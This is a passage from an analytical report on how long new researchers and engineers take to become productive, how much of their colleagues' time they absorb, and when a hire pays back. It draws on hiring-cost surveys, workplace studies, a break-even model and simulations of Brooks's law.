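There is little direct evidence on how long newcomers to research take to become fully productive. No study seems to have measured the output of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or industrial scientists from the day they joined until they matched their colleagues, as the call-centre study did for its workers.

The length of a doctorate is a poor measure of ramp-up time because degree rules and funding determine much of it. A doctorate also teaches an occupation, while ramp-up time concerns the work of one particular team. The time to a first paper has the same weakness as the time to a developer's first check-in, and a newcomer can shorten it by joining a project that is nearly finished.

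Papers are also too infrequent to show when someone has caught up. Suppose a fully productive researcher finishes two papers a year on average, a newcomer finishes one, and the papers arrive at random (a Poisson process). The experienced researcher would finish one paper or none in 41 percent of years, and the newcomer would finish two or more in 26 percent. A year's output would often fail to tell them apart, and paper counts also don't measure how important each paper is or how much each coauthor contributed.

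Estimates for research therefore have to come from jobs that resemble it. Capitano and colleagues associated slow learning with a wide range of required knowledge, little structure and a lot of freedom to decide what to do, and research has all three. Software development on a large codebase is a reasonable match for the technical side. Security analysts are probably the best match for experienced researchers, since both investigate a question for months, judge which findings matter and rely on colleagues for information and criticism. Call-centre work is a poor match because it consists of short, repeated tasks with quick feedback.

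Five months to a year seems a reasonable ramp-up time for a researcher who already knows the field and joins a project with a defined question. The lower end comes from Mellon's professionals and the upper end from developers' task counts on large projects. Someone who has to choose research questions and lead the work may well need two years or more, judging by the analysts who moved between similar firms and the experts' estimates for geologists and psychologists. Someone who is also new to the field would probably need even longer. These figures are all inferred from other occupations, so a team with even a few past hires should check them against its own experience.

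A researcher may also be useful long before becoming fully productive. A recruit who knows a method that the team lacks can help colleagues in the first month but may not yet be able to run a project there. A newcomer whose work looks finished may still depend on a senior colleague to notice that the question was wrong, and the ramp-up figures above do not include that colleague's time.

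## How much time and output experienced staff give up

Employer surveys have measured the hours that colleagues lose when a newcomer joins and the wages paid for those hours, but neither figure shows how much work the colleagues would otherwise have finished. A ten-minute question can disrupt a programmer's concentration for an hour, or have no effect if the programmer was waiting for a test to run. Evidence on lost output is scarcer and comes from the records of a few organizations.

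### Hours spent on training

Barron, Berger and Black, in *On-the-Job Training* (1997), analysed two surveys that asked US employers about their most recent hire. Employers estimated how many hours managers and supervisors had spent "away from other activities" on informal training or extra supervision during the hire's first three months, and gave a separate estimate for co-workers. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, so these estimates can be converted into the mentoring load, m.

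| | 1982 survey | 1992 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hires described | 1,916 | 1,123 |
| Managers' and supervisors' hours | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Co-workers' hours | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Both together | 75.6 | 92.2 |
| Average m over three months | 0.15 | 0.18 |

If the load fell in a straight line to zero over the three months, its starting value, m0, would be twice the average, or roughly 0.3 to 0.35. Managers and supervisors did almost two-thirds of the training, and their hours probably cost more than average.

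Training time varies widely between hires, which the averages don't show. Among the 1992 hires who got any informal training from managers, the median was 30 hours and the mean 65.5, and one in twenty got 240 hours or more. Over three months, 240 hours is almost half of a full-time job, and that counts only managers' time.

Most of the jobs were also quick to learn. Employers in the 1992 survey estimated how long someone with the right schooling but no experience in the job would need to become fully trained. Their median answer was six weeks, although a tenth said a year or more. Those slower jobs are a better guide to software or research work, and they may well account for many of the hires who took 240 hours, but the averages mostly reflect the jobs that were quicker to learn.

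For 29 percent of the 1992 hires, training lasted at least 12 weeks, about as long as the period the survey covered. The surveys therefore understate the total hours a newcomer takes, but this doesn't bias m for the first three months.

A team that wants its own figure should be careful about whom it asks. Employers reported informal training by managers for about nine in ten new hires. But in another survey, only 20 percent of people who had finished high school in 1972 recalled any informal training in their current or last job. Barron and colleagues suggest that workers don't think of asking a colleague for advice as training. If so, newcomers will underestimate the time they take. Employers can miss some of that time too, since a manager may not know how many quick questions a co-worker answers in a week.

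### What the time costs in wages

Swiss and German surveys estimate what colleagues' time costs when a firm hires skilled workers with vocational qualifications. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, divide the cost of a hire into three parts. Search costs cover advertising and interviews. Adaptation costs cover the newcomer's lower productivity and any external courses. Disruption costs are the hours existing staff spend on informal training, multiplied by their wages.

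Dividing the last two by the occupation's monthly wage makes the countries comparable. The ranges below cover firms that train apprentices and firms that don't.

| Survey | Disruption cost per hire | In months of pay | Adaptation cost, in months of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2009 | €3,450–4,270 | 0.6–0.8 | 1.6–2.1 |
| Switzerland, 2016 | €3,510–3,860 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Germany, 2012/13 | €3,980–4,840 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.6 |
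| Germany, 2017/18 | €5,040–5,750 | 2.0–2.2 | 1.5–1.6 |

Newcomers' lower productivity costs about the same in Germany and Switzerland, but colleagues' time costs about three times as much in Germany. Skilled German workers are unlikely to need three times as much help as Swiss ones. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. German firms were interviewed in person, while Swiss firms filled in a postal or online form, and an interviewer may get people to remember more hours. German firms may also invest more in each hire because stricter employment protection makes it harder to dismiss people.

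Another Swiss estimate is slightly higher. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the average cost of a hire at about 16 weeks' wages and attributes 26 percent of it, or about four weeks' wages, to disruption. For Germany, *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann) reports a total of only 4,700 euros, or a little over eight weeks' wages, which is about as much as disruption alone costs in the table. This lower total probably leaves out colleagues' time. Muehlemann describes the data as covering recruitment and adaptation, and those two items add up to between 4,300 and 5,400 euros in the later German surveys.

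A month of a newcomer's pay equals a month of experienced employees' work only if the employees who help earn as much as the newcomer. Where higher-paid managers do much of the training, the same cost represents fewer hours. The method also counts every hour of informal training as lost, although some employees will get a little of their own work done while they help.

Hiring more people also raises the cost of each one. In *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) found that the average Swiss hire cost 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on firm size, and that an additional hire could cost up to 24. Muehlemann found the same pattern in Germany, where 1 percent more hires raised total hiring costs by 1.3 percent. These totals include more than colleagues' time, so part of the increase might come from having to search harder for the last few candidates.

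A very different method gives a much higher cost estimate. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, which suggests that the worker was hard to replace, since otherwise the firm would have had no reason to pay the others more. Jäger and Heining used a model to infer from this and related effects that replacing a worker costs about two years' salary, or about one year's if some of the extra pay was for longer hours. They contrast this with the one month's pay that surveys typically find.

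The two-year figure includes the loss of the dead worker's particular skills and the cost of persuading colleagues to stay, so it can't be converted into m. It does suggest that employers who add up hours and invoices miss much of the cost of replacing someone.

### How much less code senior engineers write

In the May 2026 version of *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. They compared engineers who sat near their teammates with engineers who didn't. They therefore measured the effect of proximity, and the cost of mentoring is inferred from it.

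Before the pandemic, 49 percent of the engineers at headquarters were on teams that sat together in one building. Another 34 percent were on teams split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, often because no desk was free near the rest of the team. When the offices closed in 2020, both groups worked apart from their teammates, so any difference that proximity had caused between the groups should have shrunk.

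Colleagues at the company have to review each set of code changes, called a program, before it goes live. While the offices were open, engineers on co-located teams received 1.92 more review comments per program than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap fell to 0.57. The fall of 1.35 comments is a difference-in-differences estimate, which removes permanent differences between the two groups and any changes that affected them equally. When Emanuel and colleagues also allowed for differences between individual engineers, the estimate rose to 1.47 comments, or 18.3 percent.

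Comments from people outside the team did not fall in the same way, so it is unlikely that co-located engineers' projects needed more review before the pandemic than during it.

The cost appears when the results are split at 16 months' tenure, the average at the company.

| Co-located compared with split teams | Under 16 months' tenure | 16 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Change in comments received per program after the closure | −2.03 | −1.13 |
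| Change in comments given per program after the closure | −0.45 (not significant) | −1.09 |
| Gap in programs written per month, offices open | None | −0.76 |
| Change in programs written per month after the closure | +0.30 | +0.58 |

Senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, and the gap narrowed by 0.58 once everyone worked from home. Junior engineers wrote as many programs on either kind of team while the offices were open. After the offices closed, those who had sat with their teams wrote more than those from split teams, perhaps because they had learned from the earlier feedback.

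The company's return-to-office rules provided a second test. By then headquarters had only one building, so Emanuel and colleagues compared teams based entirely there with teams that had at least one member elsewhere. Almost half of the engineers spent time on both kinds of team, so the researchers could compare the same person in both settings. Under the first rule, in 2022, engineers were supposed to come in two days a week, but they averaged only 0.6, and output didn't differ between the two kinds of team. Under the second, they were supposed to come in three days, and attendance rose to 1.9. Engineers on co-located teams then wrote 0.91 (11.7 percent) fewer programs a month. The drop was again among experienced engineers.

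Code quality improved at the same time. Under the second rule, engineers on co-located teams were 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, which happened in about 15 percent of programs overall. They were also 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug that forced an immediate reversal, compared with an overall rate of 3.5 percent. For engineers with under 16 months' tenure, the improvements were 5.5 and 2.7 points, although the 5.5-point estimate is only weakly significant. The quality of experienced engineers' code hardly changed.

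The return-to-office result is surprisingly large given the small difference in contact between teams. On a typical day, engineers on co-located teams were in the office with 27 percent of their teammates, compared with 13 percent on the other teams. Days with the whole team present may matter more than this average, since 58 percent of co-located teams had at least one a month and almost none of the others did. But the estimated loss is imprecise, and the true loss may be smaller.

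It is unclear whether mentoring is what slowed the senior engineers down, because written feedback can explain very little of the slowdown. A junior engineer wrote about two programs a month in the company's main code-base and received two extra comments on each, or four a month. The average comment was 16 words long, and there was roughly one junior engineer for every senior one. Even if 0.58 programs represents only a day and a half of work, each extra comment would have had to take a senior engineer about three hours to account for the loss.

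The rest of the loss must come from something the review system didn't record. It could be explanations at somebody's desk, which would count as mentoring, or noise and chat. Noise should slow junior engineers down too, but their output was no lower when they sat with their teams. That supports the mentoring explanation, although help from colleagues might have made up for the distraction. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

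If senior engineers wrote the average two programs a month in the main code-base, the loss of 0.58 programs a month is 29 percent of their output. But engineers also write code elsewhere in the company, and the later data, which cover all of it, imply nearly eight programs a month, so the loss is only 7 percent. With about one junior engineer for each senior one, sitting together would then add roughly 0.1 to 0.3 to m. Engineers on split teams also mentor, so the full load is higher than this increase unless much of the loss came from distraction. The records end in mid-2024, so they don't show how AI-generated code has changed the reviewing load since.

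A newcomer who sits apart from the team can also reduce the help that existing teammates give each other. When 16 teams hired someone who had to sit in another building, feedback among the original teammates, who still sat together, fell by 1.71 comments per program compared with teams whose new member sat nearby. Emanuel and colleagues think this happened because teams moved their meetings online for everyone if one person was elsewhere. The result is tentative because only 16 teams made such a hire.

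The company also lost some of what its senior engineers had invested. During the closure, 1.2 percent of engineers from co-located teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9 percent of those from split teams.

### What a whole team loses

A team's total output includes the newcomer's work, so it comes closer to net contribution than to m. In *How Costly is Turnover?*, Kuhn and Yu (2019) used daily sales figures from 118 menswear stores in China, each with a target of two to seven sales staff. All staff had to give two weeks' notice, so Kuhn and Yu could separate the effects of a departure from any poor sales that might have prompted it.

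Sales fell around the day the worker gave notice, just before she left, while the store was a person short, and just after the replacement joined, during onboarding. Each of these four falls accounted for about a quarter of the total loss. Kuhn and Yu attribute the first to the time colleagues spent helping to recruit, and the second to lower effort once everyone knew the worker was leaving.

Each departure cost the company a modest amount in total, equal to 63 days of one worker's wages or 9.4 days of sales per worker. The two figures differ so much because wages are a small part of a store's costs, which are mostly rent. If onboarding makes up a quarter of the total, it costs about 16 days of wages, or a little over two days of one worker's sales.

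Team sales fell even when the new worker already had experience in the company and the industry. Kuhn and Yu conclude that part of the cost comes from learning to work with a new person, and they cite a similar result for hospital nursing teams. This fits the finding that heart surgeons' results improved only with practice at the same hospital. An experienced hire may reduce the mentoring load but probably won't eliminate it.

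Specialist teams are likely to lose more than these stores did. Sales staff have largely the same duties, so any of them can show a newcomer what to do, but on a research team only one person may understand a particular experiment. The stores' replacements often started before the old worker left, and the company could call on trained temporary staff. Only a quarter of departures left a store short-staffed. Shop assistants can also learn most of the job within weeks, so sales recover quickly.

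Lost time also affects shops and research teams differently. A customer who walks out while two assistants are talking may never come back, so the loss shows up in that day's sales. A researcher who spends an afternoon explaining a codebase may make up the time that evening, but many such afternoons may delay a paper by a month. Either effect would be hard to find in a research team's records.

### What incumbents gain

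Newcomers can also raise the output of existing staff. In *Learning by Hiring*, Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016) studied how the arrival of new scientists affected the research performance of their colleagues in 94 US university departments of chemical engineering. They tracked everyone who joined or left. Many earlier studies relied on patents, which show a move only if the person patented something both before and after it.

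Slavova and colleagues suggest that incumbents might do better because they can learn from the new colleague and may work harder when they compare themselves with that person. The positive effect was stronger for incumbents who had joined the department more recently, who are probably less settled in their routines. It was also stronger in departments where people collaborated more, and in departments with less diverse expertise.

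These conditions would make sense if the new scientist's knowledge caused the gain, because people who work together on similar problems have more to learn from each other. But a department with growing funds and a rising reputation may hire more people and publish more anyway. And if people produce more because they compare themselves with their colleagues, some of the gain is extra effort, which a team can't count on from people who are already working as hard as they can.

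Academic departments usually hire people who are already trained and bring their own research agenda. A team that takes on a recent graduate will do more teaching and may learn less in return. The losses and gains may also affect different people. At the online retailer, the engineers with the longest tenure lost output, while in the chemical engineering departments, the existing staff with the shortest tenure gained most from new arrivals.

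For planning, it's better to count such gains in net contribution when they arrive than to subtract them from m. Most of the mentoring comes at the start, while a new idea may take months to raise anyone's output but can remain useful for years.

### A range for the mentoring load

To calculate m from the hiring-cost surveys, one must assume a period over which colleagues gave their time. Six months is a reasonable choice for skilled work, given the ramp-up times for developers and other professionals. The Swiss and German figures in the table are based on this period and on counting a month of pay as a month of work.

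| Evidence | Incumbent time per newcomer | Period | Average m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues, US employers | 76–92 hours | First three months | 0.15–0.18 |
| Aepli and colleagues; Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, Swiss employers | 0.6–1 month | Six months, assumed | 0.10–0.16 |
| Aepli and colleagues, German employers | 1.9–2.2 months | Six months, assumed | 0.31–0.37 |
| Emanuel and colleagues, senior engineers | Inferred from lost output | While teams sat together | 0.1–0.3, on top of mentoring at a distance |

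A defensible range for m is 0.15 to 0.35, averaged over the first six months. The low end is based on the hours that US employers reported, with some support from the Swiss surveys. The high end is based on the German surveys, and would be about twice as high if colleagues had given all that time in the first three months. The training overhead assumed in simulations of software projects, 25 percent, is in the middle of the range. If the load falls in a straight line to zero, m0 is between 0.3 and 0.7, which includes the 0.5 in Brooks's worked example.

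A range of 0.15 to 0.35 of a full-time week is six to 14 hours of colleagues' time. The upper half of the range is a better planning estimate for a specialist team, because the low end comes largely from jobs that people learn in a few weeks. For someone new to the field, even 0.35 may be too low.

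## When a hire starts to add more than they cost

Ramp-up time and mentoring load together determine when a newcomer becomes a net gain. The simple model below combines them and is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It assumes that a newcomer's output rises linearly from zero on the first day to full productivity after T months, while the mentoring load falls linearly from m0 to zero over the same period.

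### Break-even and payback

After t months, the newcomer's output is p = t/T and the mentoring load is m = m0(1 − t/T). Net contribution is the difference between them:

p − m = (1 + m0)t/T − m0

This starts at −m0 and rises steadily. It reaches zero at the break-even time:

T·m0/(1 + m0)

After break-even, the team gains output every month, but it still has to make up the earlier losses. Because net contribution rises in a straight line, the gains after break-even mirror the losses before it. Payback therefore takes exactly twice as long as break-even, provided that m0 is no more than 1. The accumulated loss is largest at break-even, when it equals T·m0²/(2(1 + m0)) person-months. This is the area of a triangle whose height is m0 and whose base is the break-even time.

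Suppose T is 12 months and m0 is 0.5. Break-even comes at month 4, when the newcomer produces a third of a full workload and takes up a third of an incumbent's time. The team is then one person-month behind, and it catches up at month 8. By the end of the year, the newcomer has added a net three person-months, compared with 12 for a fully productive person.

Doubling T doubles all three results. Doubling m0 from 0.3 to 0.6 delays break-even by only about 60 percent, but it more than triples the deepest loss. The estimate of T therefore matters most for predicting when a hire will break even, but m0 also matters to a team that can't absorb a bad quarter. The model measures work and leaves out the newcomer's salary, so breaking even financially takes longer.

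### When a senior's time is worth more

A mentor's time may be worth more than average. If v is the value of a senior's time relative to a ramped-up newcomer's, every formula above still works with v·m0 in place of m0.

With v = 3 in the same example, the starting load becomes 1.5 and break-even moves from month 4 to month 7.2. When the newcomer reaches full productivity at month 12, the team is still three person-months behind, given by T(v·m0 − 1)/2. It then recovers one person-month each month, so when v·m0 is above 1, the payback time is T(1 + v·m0)/2, which is 15 months here.

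The table uses T = 12 months and the range of 0.3 to 0.7 for m0 that the employer surveys suggest.

| m0 | v | Break-even (month) | Payback (month) | Deepest loss (person-months of a ramped-up newcomer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 8.1 | 18.6 | 8.5 |

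Break-even always comes before month T, however valuable the seniors are, but payback has no such limit, so someone in a fixed-term post may leave before it. A researcher on a one-year contract with m0 = 0.5 and v = 3 would leave the team three person-months behind, even after being a net gain in each of the last four months.

The value of 3 is only an illustration, and none of the mentoring studies measured v. A team can roughly estimate v by asking how many months of a competent junior's work it would trade for one month of the senior's. The answer will differ between seniors, which is a reason to choose mentors with some care.

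### What the newcomer does while learning

Few newcomers start at zero productivity. If a newcomer starts at a share p0 of full productivity, and productivity then rises in a straight line, the formulas hold with v·m0 − p0 in place of v·m0. A newcomer whose p0 is above v·m0 is a net gain from the first day. The Dutch call-centre agents, who started at 61 percent of their one-year level, would have been a net gain from the start unless each took up more than three-fifths of a colleague's time.

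The blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* assumes instead that a newcomer contributes nothing until training is over. It calculates that a hire can help before a deadline only if the time left after training exceeds the effort colleagues put into the training, divided by the trained person's output per month. With Brooks's figures of one month's training and half a month of a trainer's time per newcomer, the hire helps if the project has more than a month and a half to run.

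In the example with T = 12 and m0 = 0.5, the same inequality puts the break-even point at month 15 instead of month 8. Colleagues spend three person-months on training over the year, and the newcomer then needs another three months to make up for that time. Both calculations use the same ramp-up time and mentoring hours, so the seven-month difference comes entirely from the work the newcomer does while learning.

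A researcher who spends the first months reading is closer to the blog's assumption, while a developer who starts with small, useful fixes is closer to the straight line, or above it. The post's author admits to having "no idea" how long a newcomer takes to reach steady output. The author also points out that counting a mentor's hours misses the delays to people waiting for the mentor's work.

### A team that keeps growing

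When a team hires continuously, its output per head depends on how fast it grows.

Suppose headcount grows exponentially at a constant rate g and nobody leaves. The share of staff who joined a months ago is then proportional to e^(−ga), so recent arrivals outnumber earlier ones. Each person with less than T months on the team falls short of an incumbent's output by (1 + m0)(1 − a/T), counting the mentors' lost time. Adding up these shortfalls gives output per head as a fraction of an incumbent's:

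1 − (1 + m0)[1 − (1 − e^(−gT))/(gT)]

Here g is the continuous growth rate. For a team that grows by 25 percent a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.25. If g is a yearly rate, T must be in years. The table again uses T = 12 months and m0 = 0.5, and is for a team that was fully productive before it began to grow.

| Growth in headcount per year | Output per head after the first year | Lowest total output in the first year, compared with the start | Total output after one year, compared with the start |
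|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 98% | 106% |
| 50% | 73% | 96% | 110% |
| 100% | 58% | 93% | 116% |

A team that doubles every year produces only 58 percent as much per head as one that doesn't grow. Its total output falls by about 7 percent over the first four or five months and returns to its starting level in the ninth. By the end of the first year, the team has twice as many people but produces only 16 percent more. After that, output per head stays at the lower level, so total output grows as fast as headcount.

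By month 12, all three teams produce more than they would have without hiring. The calculation doesn't show whether the extra output is worth the salaries. It also assumes that m0 stays the same however many newcomers each mentor has, which becomes less plausible the faster a team grows.

Departures lower output per head further because the team also has to train replacements. If people leave at a constant rate regardless of how long they have been there, the leaving rate adds to g in the formula. For a team that grows by 25 percent a year, losing 20 percent of its people a year lowers output per head from 84 percent to 71 percent.

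The airline People Express may be a real example of this problem. Han's 1997 MIT thesis, *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*, attributes the airline's bankruptcy to a strategy of rapid growth and intensive training, which left it with too many inexperienced employees and too much time spent on training. Airlines fail for many reasons, so this case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

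### Simulations of Brooks's law

Researchers have built much more detailed models of when adding people makes a software project late. Most descend from one that Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick developed at MIT in the 1980s. They used system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities such as staff numbers and unfinished work affect one another over time, and based the model on published research and 27 interviews with project managers in five organizations.

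Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the Portability of Quantitative Software Estimation Models*, simulated one project under three hiring policies. When the project fell behind, its manager chose a target team size, from the current size up to the size needed to finish on schedule, depending on how willing the manager was to hire. If the team had 8 people and needed 12, a fully willing manager would aim for 12, a half-willing one would aim for 10, and an unwilling one would keep the 8 and move the deadline.

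In the base case, recruiting someone took 40 working days and the newcomer took 80 to become productive, so managers became reluctant to hire 180 working days before the expected finish and stopped hiring 36 days before it. The aggressive policy, which Abdel-Hamid and Madnick took from a growing consulting company, left out the 80 days newcomers needed to become productive. Under that policy, managers hired freely until 60 working days before the finish and stopped hiring 12 days before it.

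| Policy | Cost (person-days) | Duration (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the planned team size | 3,559 | 488 |
| Base case | 3,795 | 430 |
| Aggressive late hiring | 4,322 | 373 |

More hiring made the project more expensive but finished it sooner. Each day saved took about four extra person-days when moving from the planned team size to the base case, and about nine when moving from the base case to the aggressive policy. These runs compare whole policies, so they can't show whether the last hires helped. By the straight-line model, someone with a ramp-up time of 80 working days and an m0 of 0.5 needs 53 working days to break even, so a person who arrives with 20 days left won't do so on that project. The consulting company didn't mind, because it had a backlog of clients and could almost always move its new people to another job.

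The project also cost 22 percent more when everybody worked on it half-time, so that it needed twice as many people. Most of the increase came from communication, but about a tenth came from training, since a half-time newcomer needs as much training as a full-time one.

Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, checked the model against DE-A, a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA had planned for 1,100 person-days of work over 320 working days, but the project took 2,200 person-days over 380 working days. Because the launch date depended on the software, managers hired heavily near the end. The simulation reproduced this pattern closely. Abdel-Hamid then simulated the project again with two different initial estimates of the work, both with a planned duration of 237 days. The high estimate led managers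 to assemble a large team early, and the project finished after 243 days. The low estimate led them to start with a small team and add people late, and the project took 316 days.

The early team had an advantage, but it also used more labor, 3,516 person-days compared with 2,588. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of when people were hired from the effect of how many were hired. The result is still consistent with the payback model, in which a newcomer who arrives early has more time to make up for the productivity lost to training.

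Abdel-Hamid (1989) found in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* that the rates at which people leave, join and become productive could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. In the anniversary edition of his book, Brooks later reported Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's overall conclusion that adding people to a late project always makes it more costly but doesn't always make it later.

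Simpler versions of the simulation have become teaching examples. The McGill University assignment *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes* and Smallshire's conference talk *Predictive Models of Development Teams and the Systems They Build* both assume that each newcomer needs 25 percent of an experienced person's time for 20 days. They also both set newcomers' output at 0.8 times the nominal rate and experienced people's at 1.2 times.

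With these settings, a newcomer's net contribution is always positive. From the first day, the newcomer produces 0.67 of an experienced colleague's output and mentoring takes up 0.25, for a net gain of 0.42. If adding such people makes a project late, the cause must be something other than slow ramp-up and mentoring.

In Smallshire's simulation, communication slowed the team much more than training did. A team of 20 newcomers with 500 units of work finished after 215 days without training overhead and after 220 days with it. Once the simulation also included communication overhead, which grows with the square of team size, the same team needed 286 days. Adding five people on day 110 shortened this to 283 days, but adding ten lengthened it to 307. Extending the ramp-up from 20 days to 30 added only six days to the original 286.

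The increase from 220 to 286 days implies that communication takes about 23 percent of a 20-person team's output. If that share grows with the square of team size, it reaches 52 percent for 30 people, and 30 fully trained people produce about 6 percent less than 20 did. The ten extra people would therefore slow the project down even if they needed no training.

The McGill assignment has the same feature in a more extreme form. By my calculation from its settings, a team of three would finish its 500 units of work on about day 509. Adding two people on day 100 brings that forward to about day 402, but adding five brings it forward only to about day 495. Neither addition delays the project, although the assignment tells students to expect Brooks's law. Its formula also implies that a team of ten would produce nothing. The assignment calls this kind of formula naive, and researchers disagree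 about how much communication slows larger teams, so I'd put little weight on any simulated delay that depends on such a formula.

Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, tried to model a small team more realistically, with developers coordinating with only some of their colleagues. In the model, new hires worked at 50 percent of capacity for two months and 75 percent for another four, before reaching 95 percent. The team of eight had a 12-month schedule but needed just over 24 months. When the manager decided after month eight to hire four more people, who began arriving in month ten, the project finished only marginally earlier.

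The reason for such a small gain is unclear. The model included no mentoring time, and without extra coordination, adding four people with over a year left should have saved about four months. Caulfield and colleagues suspect "some constraining force" but don't identify it.

One likely constraint in real projects is that some tasks must wait for others. In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) found that adding people always raised the cost of a simulated project, but delayed the project only if enough of its tasks had to be done in sequence. In each project, adding enough people could still help before a certain date. In *Software Process Concurrence*, Madachy uses the example of a ten-storey building, where nobody can start on the second floor until the first is finished. Translating an existing program into another language is nearly the opposite, because each person can work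 on a separate piece until the final integration.

Madachy points out that under a model based only on staff and productivity, a project with unlimited people would finish in almost no time. The net-contribution model has the same weakness because it assumes the newcomer always has something useful to do. Its payback times are therefore likely to be optimistic for a team whose next step depends on one experiment.

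It may be optimistic about quality too. In Abdel-Hamid's original model, as Han describes it, newcomers make more errors than experienced staff, and the team has to correct those errors later, which means redoing some of the newcomers' early work.

### Does the law hold only late in a project?

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell argues that Brooks's law can apply only to the final phases of a project. Nobody would expect two people who join a 12-month project at the end of month two to delay it. But managers rarely know which phase their project is in. According to McConnell, most project teams believe they are 90 percent complete for the last half of the project. A manager who expects to finish in three weeks sees no point in hiring, then regrets that decision six months later.

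Adding a person makes a project finish sooner if the project has longer left to run than that person's payback time. The table gives the longest ramp-up time at which a hire still helps when v = 1.

| Time left in the project | m0 = 0.3 | m0 = 0.5 | m0 = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.5 months | 1.0 month | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 months | 10.8 months | 7.5 months | 6.1 months |
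| 7 months | 15.2 months | 10.5 months | 8.5 months |

In McConnell's example, two people joined in month 11 and the project shipped in month 16, so they had about five months to contribute. With m0 = 0.5, they helped the project if their ramp-up time was under seven and a half months. If it was six months, the two of them added about 1.2 person-months of work by the release. If it was 12 months, they reduced the work done by about 1.9 person-months. The developers who blamed Brooks's law could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on the ramp-up time, which nobody in the example knew.

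The model supports McConnell's logic, but the "final phases" can be very long. With T = 12 months and m0 = 0.5, they are the last eight months, or two-thirds of a one-year project. If the seniors' time is worth three times as much as the new hire's, the hire takes 15 months to break even, so even someone hired on the first day of a one-year project would not help it. The hire could still be worthwhile for an organization that will employ the person on its next project.

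McConnell also calls Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative", because three people can't do enough in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. That criticism is fair for Brooks's example but less convincing for a project in month 11, when there is far more to learn. Measured ramp-up times for developers are also mostly longer than a month.

McConnell's advice to add people to chaotic projects has a related problem. These projects are likely to have more time left than their managers think, which favours hiring. But he also says that newcomers to well-controlled projects need less training and can work more independently, because the documentation and designs are better. Chaotic projects would then have a longer T and a higher m0, and the longer payback period would use up some of the extra time.

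## What happens when several newcomers join at once

In the net-contribution model, every newcomer has the same ramp-up time and mentoring load, however many others are learning at the same time, so four newcomers reduce the team's output exactly four times as much as one. But a team's seniors have limited time. If four newcomers start together, the seniors can give each of them the usual help and get much less of their own work done, or they can keep their total teaching time fixed, so that each newcomer gets a quarter of the help, learns more slowly and perhaps never becomes productive. Onboarding congestion is the fall in each newcomer's chance of becoming productive as the junior/senior ratio (the number of newcomers still ramping up divided by the number of incumbents) rises.

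Group teaching, however, reduces the time staff spend per newcomer, because explaining a codebase to four people takes little longer than explaining it to one. In Brooks's worked example, one existing staff member trains both newcomers in the same month. Senior staff can't combine reviews in this way, because each newcomer makes different mistakes. Reasoning alone therefore can't show whether newcomers reduce existing staff's productivity more when they join together or separately.

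### Congestion on GitHub

The most direct measurement is in *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R&D* (Bloesch and Weber, 2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper. Bloesch and Weber suspected that companies change their research spending slowly because existing staff can bring only so many new people up to speed at a time. They tested for this limit using records up to mid-2019 from 36,537 public software projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 merged contributions. The figures below are from the November 2023 version. In the abstract of a revision dated October 2026, they still call this congestion economically significant, though the exact estimates may have changed.

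Bloesch and Weber first measured how long newcomers take to settle in. They recorded how long reviewers took to approve each of nearly 10.9 million contributions and how many comments each one received. They compared each person's contributions at different times on the same project and allowed for how long the person had been on GitHub, so general programming experience is unlikely to explain the results. Approval time and the number of comments both fell over the first six months on a project, then roughly levelled off. Approval time stayed between about six and eight days throughout, so it fell by a quarter at most.

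Approval time measures productivity only indirectly. Reviewers may approve a familiar contributor's work faster because they trust the person, even if the code is no better. But experienced contributors tend to take on harder tasks, which take longer to approve, so the real improvement may be larger than the measured one. The six months are also only a lower bound on T for a team that needs people to take over difficult work.

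Bloesch and Weber measured congestion as the ratio of juniors to seniors among the people active on each project each month. Juniors had been on the project for less than six months and had not yet reviewed anyone else's code. Everyone else was a senior. A junior counted as successfully onboarded if they eventually stayed six months or reviewed someone else's code. The researchers used 1,044,039 cases of a junior joining a project to estimate how the chance of success varied with the ratio at the time. They controlled for permanent differences between projects, a steady trend in each project, the calendar year and the age of the newcomer's account.

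The chance of success fell as the ratio rose. With x as the junior/senior ratio, a straight line approximates the chance as:

ρ(x) = 0.47 − 0.07x

One equation in the paper has 0.7 instead of 0.07. This must be a misprint, since 0.7 would make the chance negative at one junior per senior, and the paper's graph and later calculations use 0.07.

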